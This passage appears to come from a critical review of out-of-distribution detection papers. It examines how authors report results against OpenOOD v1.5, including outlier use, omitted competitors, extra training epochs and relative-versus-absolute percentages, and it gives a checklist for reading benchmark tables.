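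Denipitiyage and colleagues keep the three groups from OpenOOD v1.5, but they highlight the five best results in each column across all the groups. They acknowledge that OE beats RankOOD on average near-OOD detection and attribute this to OE's access to outliers. In their appendix, they call OE's evaluation "less reliable" because OE is biased toward the outliers it trained on. This criticism is fair for Tiny ImageNet but less convincing for house numbers, where OE beat RankOOD on CIFAR-10 by 99.6% to 94.7% without training on anything similar.

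Lunardi and colleagues use a clearer format. Their main table puts the results with outliers in a separate row directly below the same method's results without them, so readers can see what the extra data added. But they write that the version with outliers has the "strongest near-OOD detection results among all evaluated approaches", although none of the competing methods in that table used outliers. Without outliers, HyperTF's error on the UCR archive was 12.91%, only 0.02 percentage points lower than the next best method's.

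Both papers state clearly where they used auxiliary outliers in training. That is encouraging, but two papers can't establish how common the practice is.

### Reading a results table

A reader who wants to know whether one detector is really better than another should look for the following:

- The data behind each row, including any OOD examples used for tuning and any large dataset used for pretraining. If a method used outliers, the most informative comparison is with the same method without them.
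- The score for each OOD dataset. If a method's lead disappears when one dataset is removed, the reader should find out what is special about that dataset before trusting the average.
- Missing competitors. Denipitiyage and colleagues rank RankOOD third of 35 methods by average far-OOD AUROC, at 89.65%. They leave out RotPred and NPOS, for which the figures of Zhang and colleagues average 92.53% and 90.28% over the same three ID datasets. With those two included, RankOOD would be fifth.
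- The amount of training. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained RankOOD for 500 passes through the CIFAR data, while the standard in OpenOOD v1.5 is 100. Some of the difference between methods could come from this.
- The meaning of percentages. RankOOD's reported 4.3% reduction in FPR95 on one near-OOD test is relative to the earlier error. The actual change was from 52.30% to 50.05%, or 2.25 percentage points.
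- The exact name of the dataset. Denipitiyage and colleagues call the ID dataset in that test TinyImageNet, but it is OpenOOD's ImageNet-200, a different selection of 200 classes.
- Classification accuracy. With ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset, UDG lowered it from 86.37% to 68.11%, a loss that few users would accept even for much better detection.
- The time needed to check an image. Zhang and colleagues warn that methods such as RotPred and KNN can be orders of magnitude slower than simple detectors. A network trained with OE can use MSP, which adds almost no time, so a user with a slow processor might prefer it even where RotPred has a higher AUROC.
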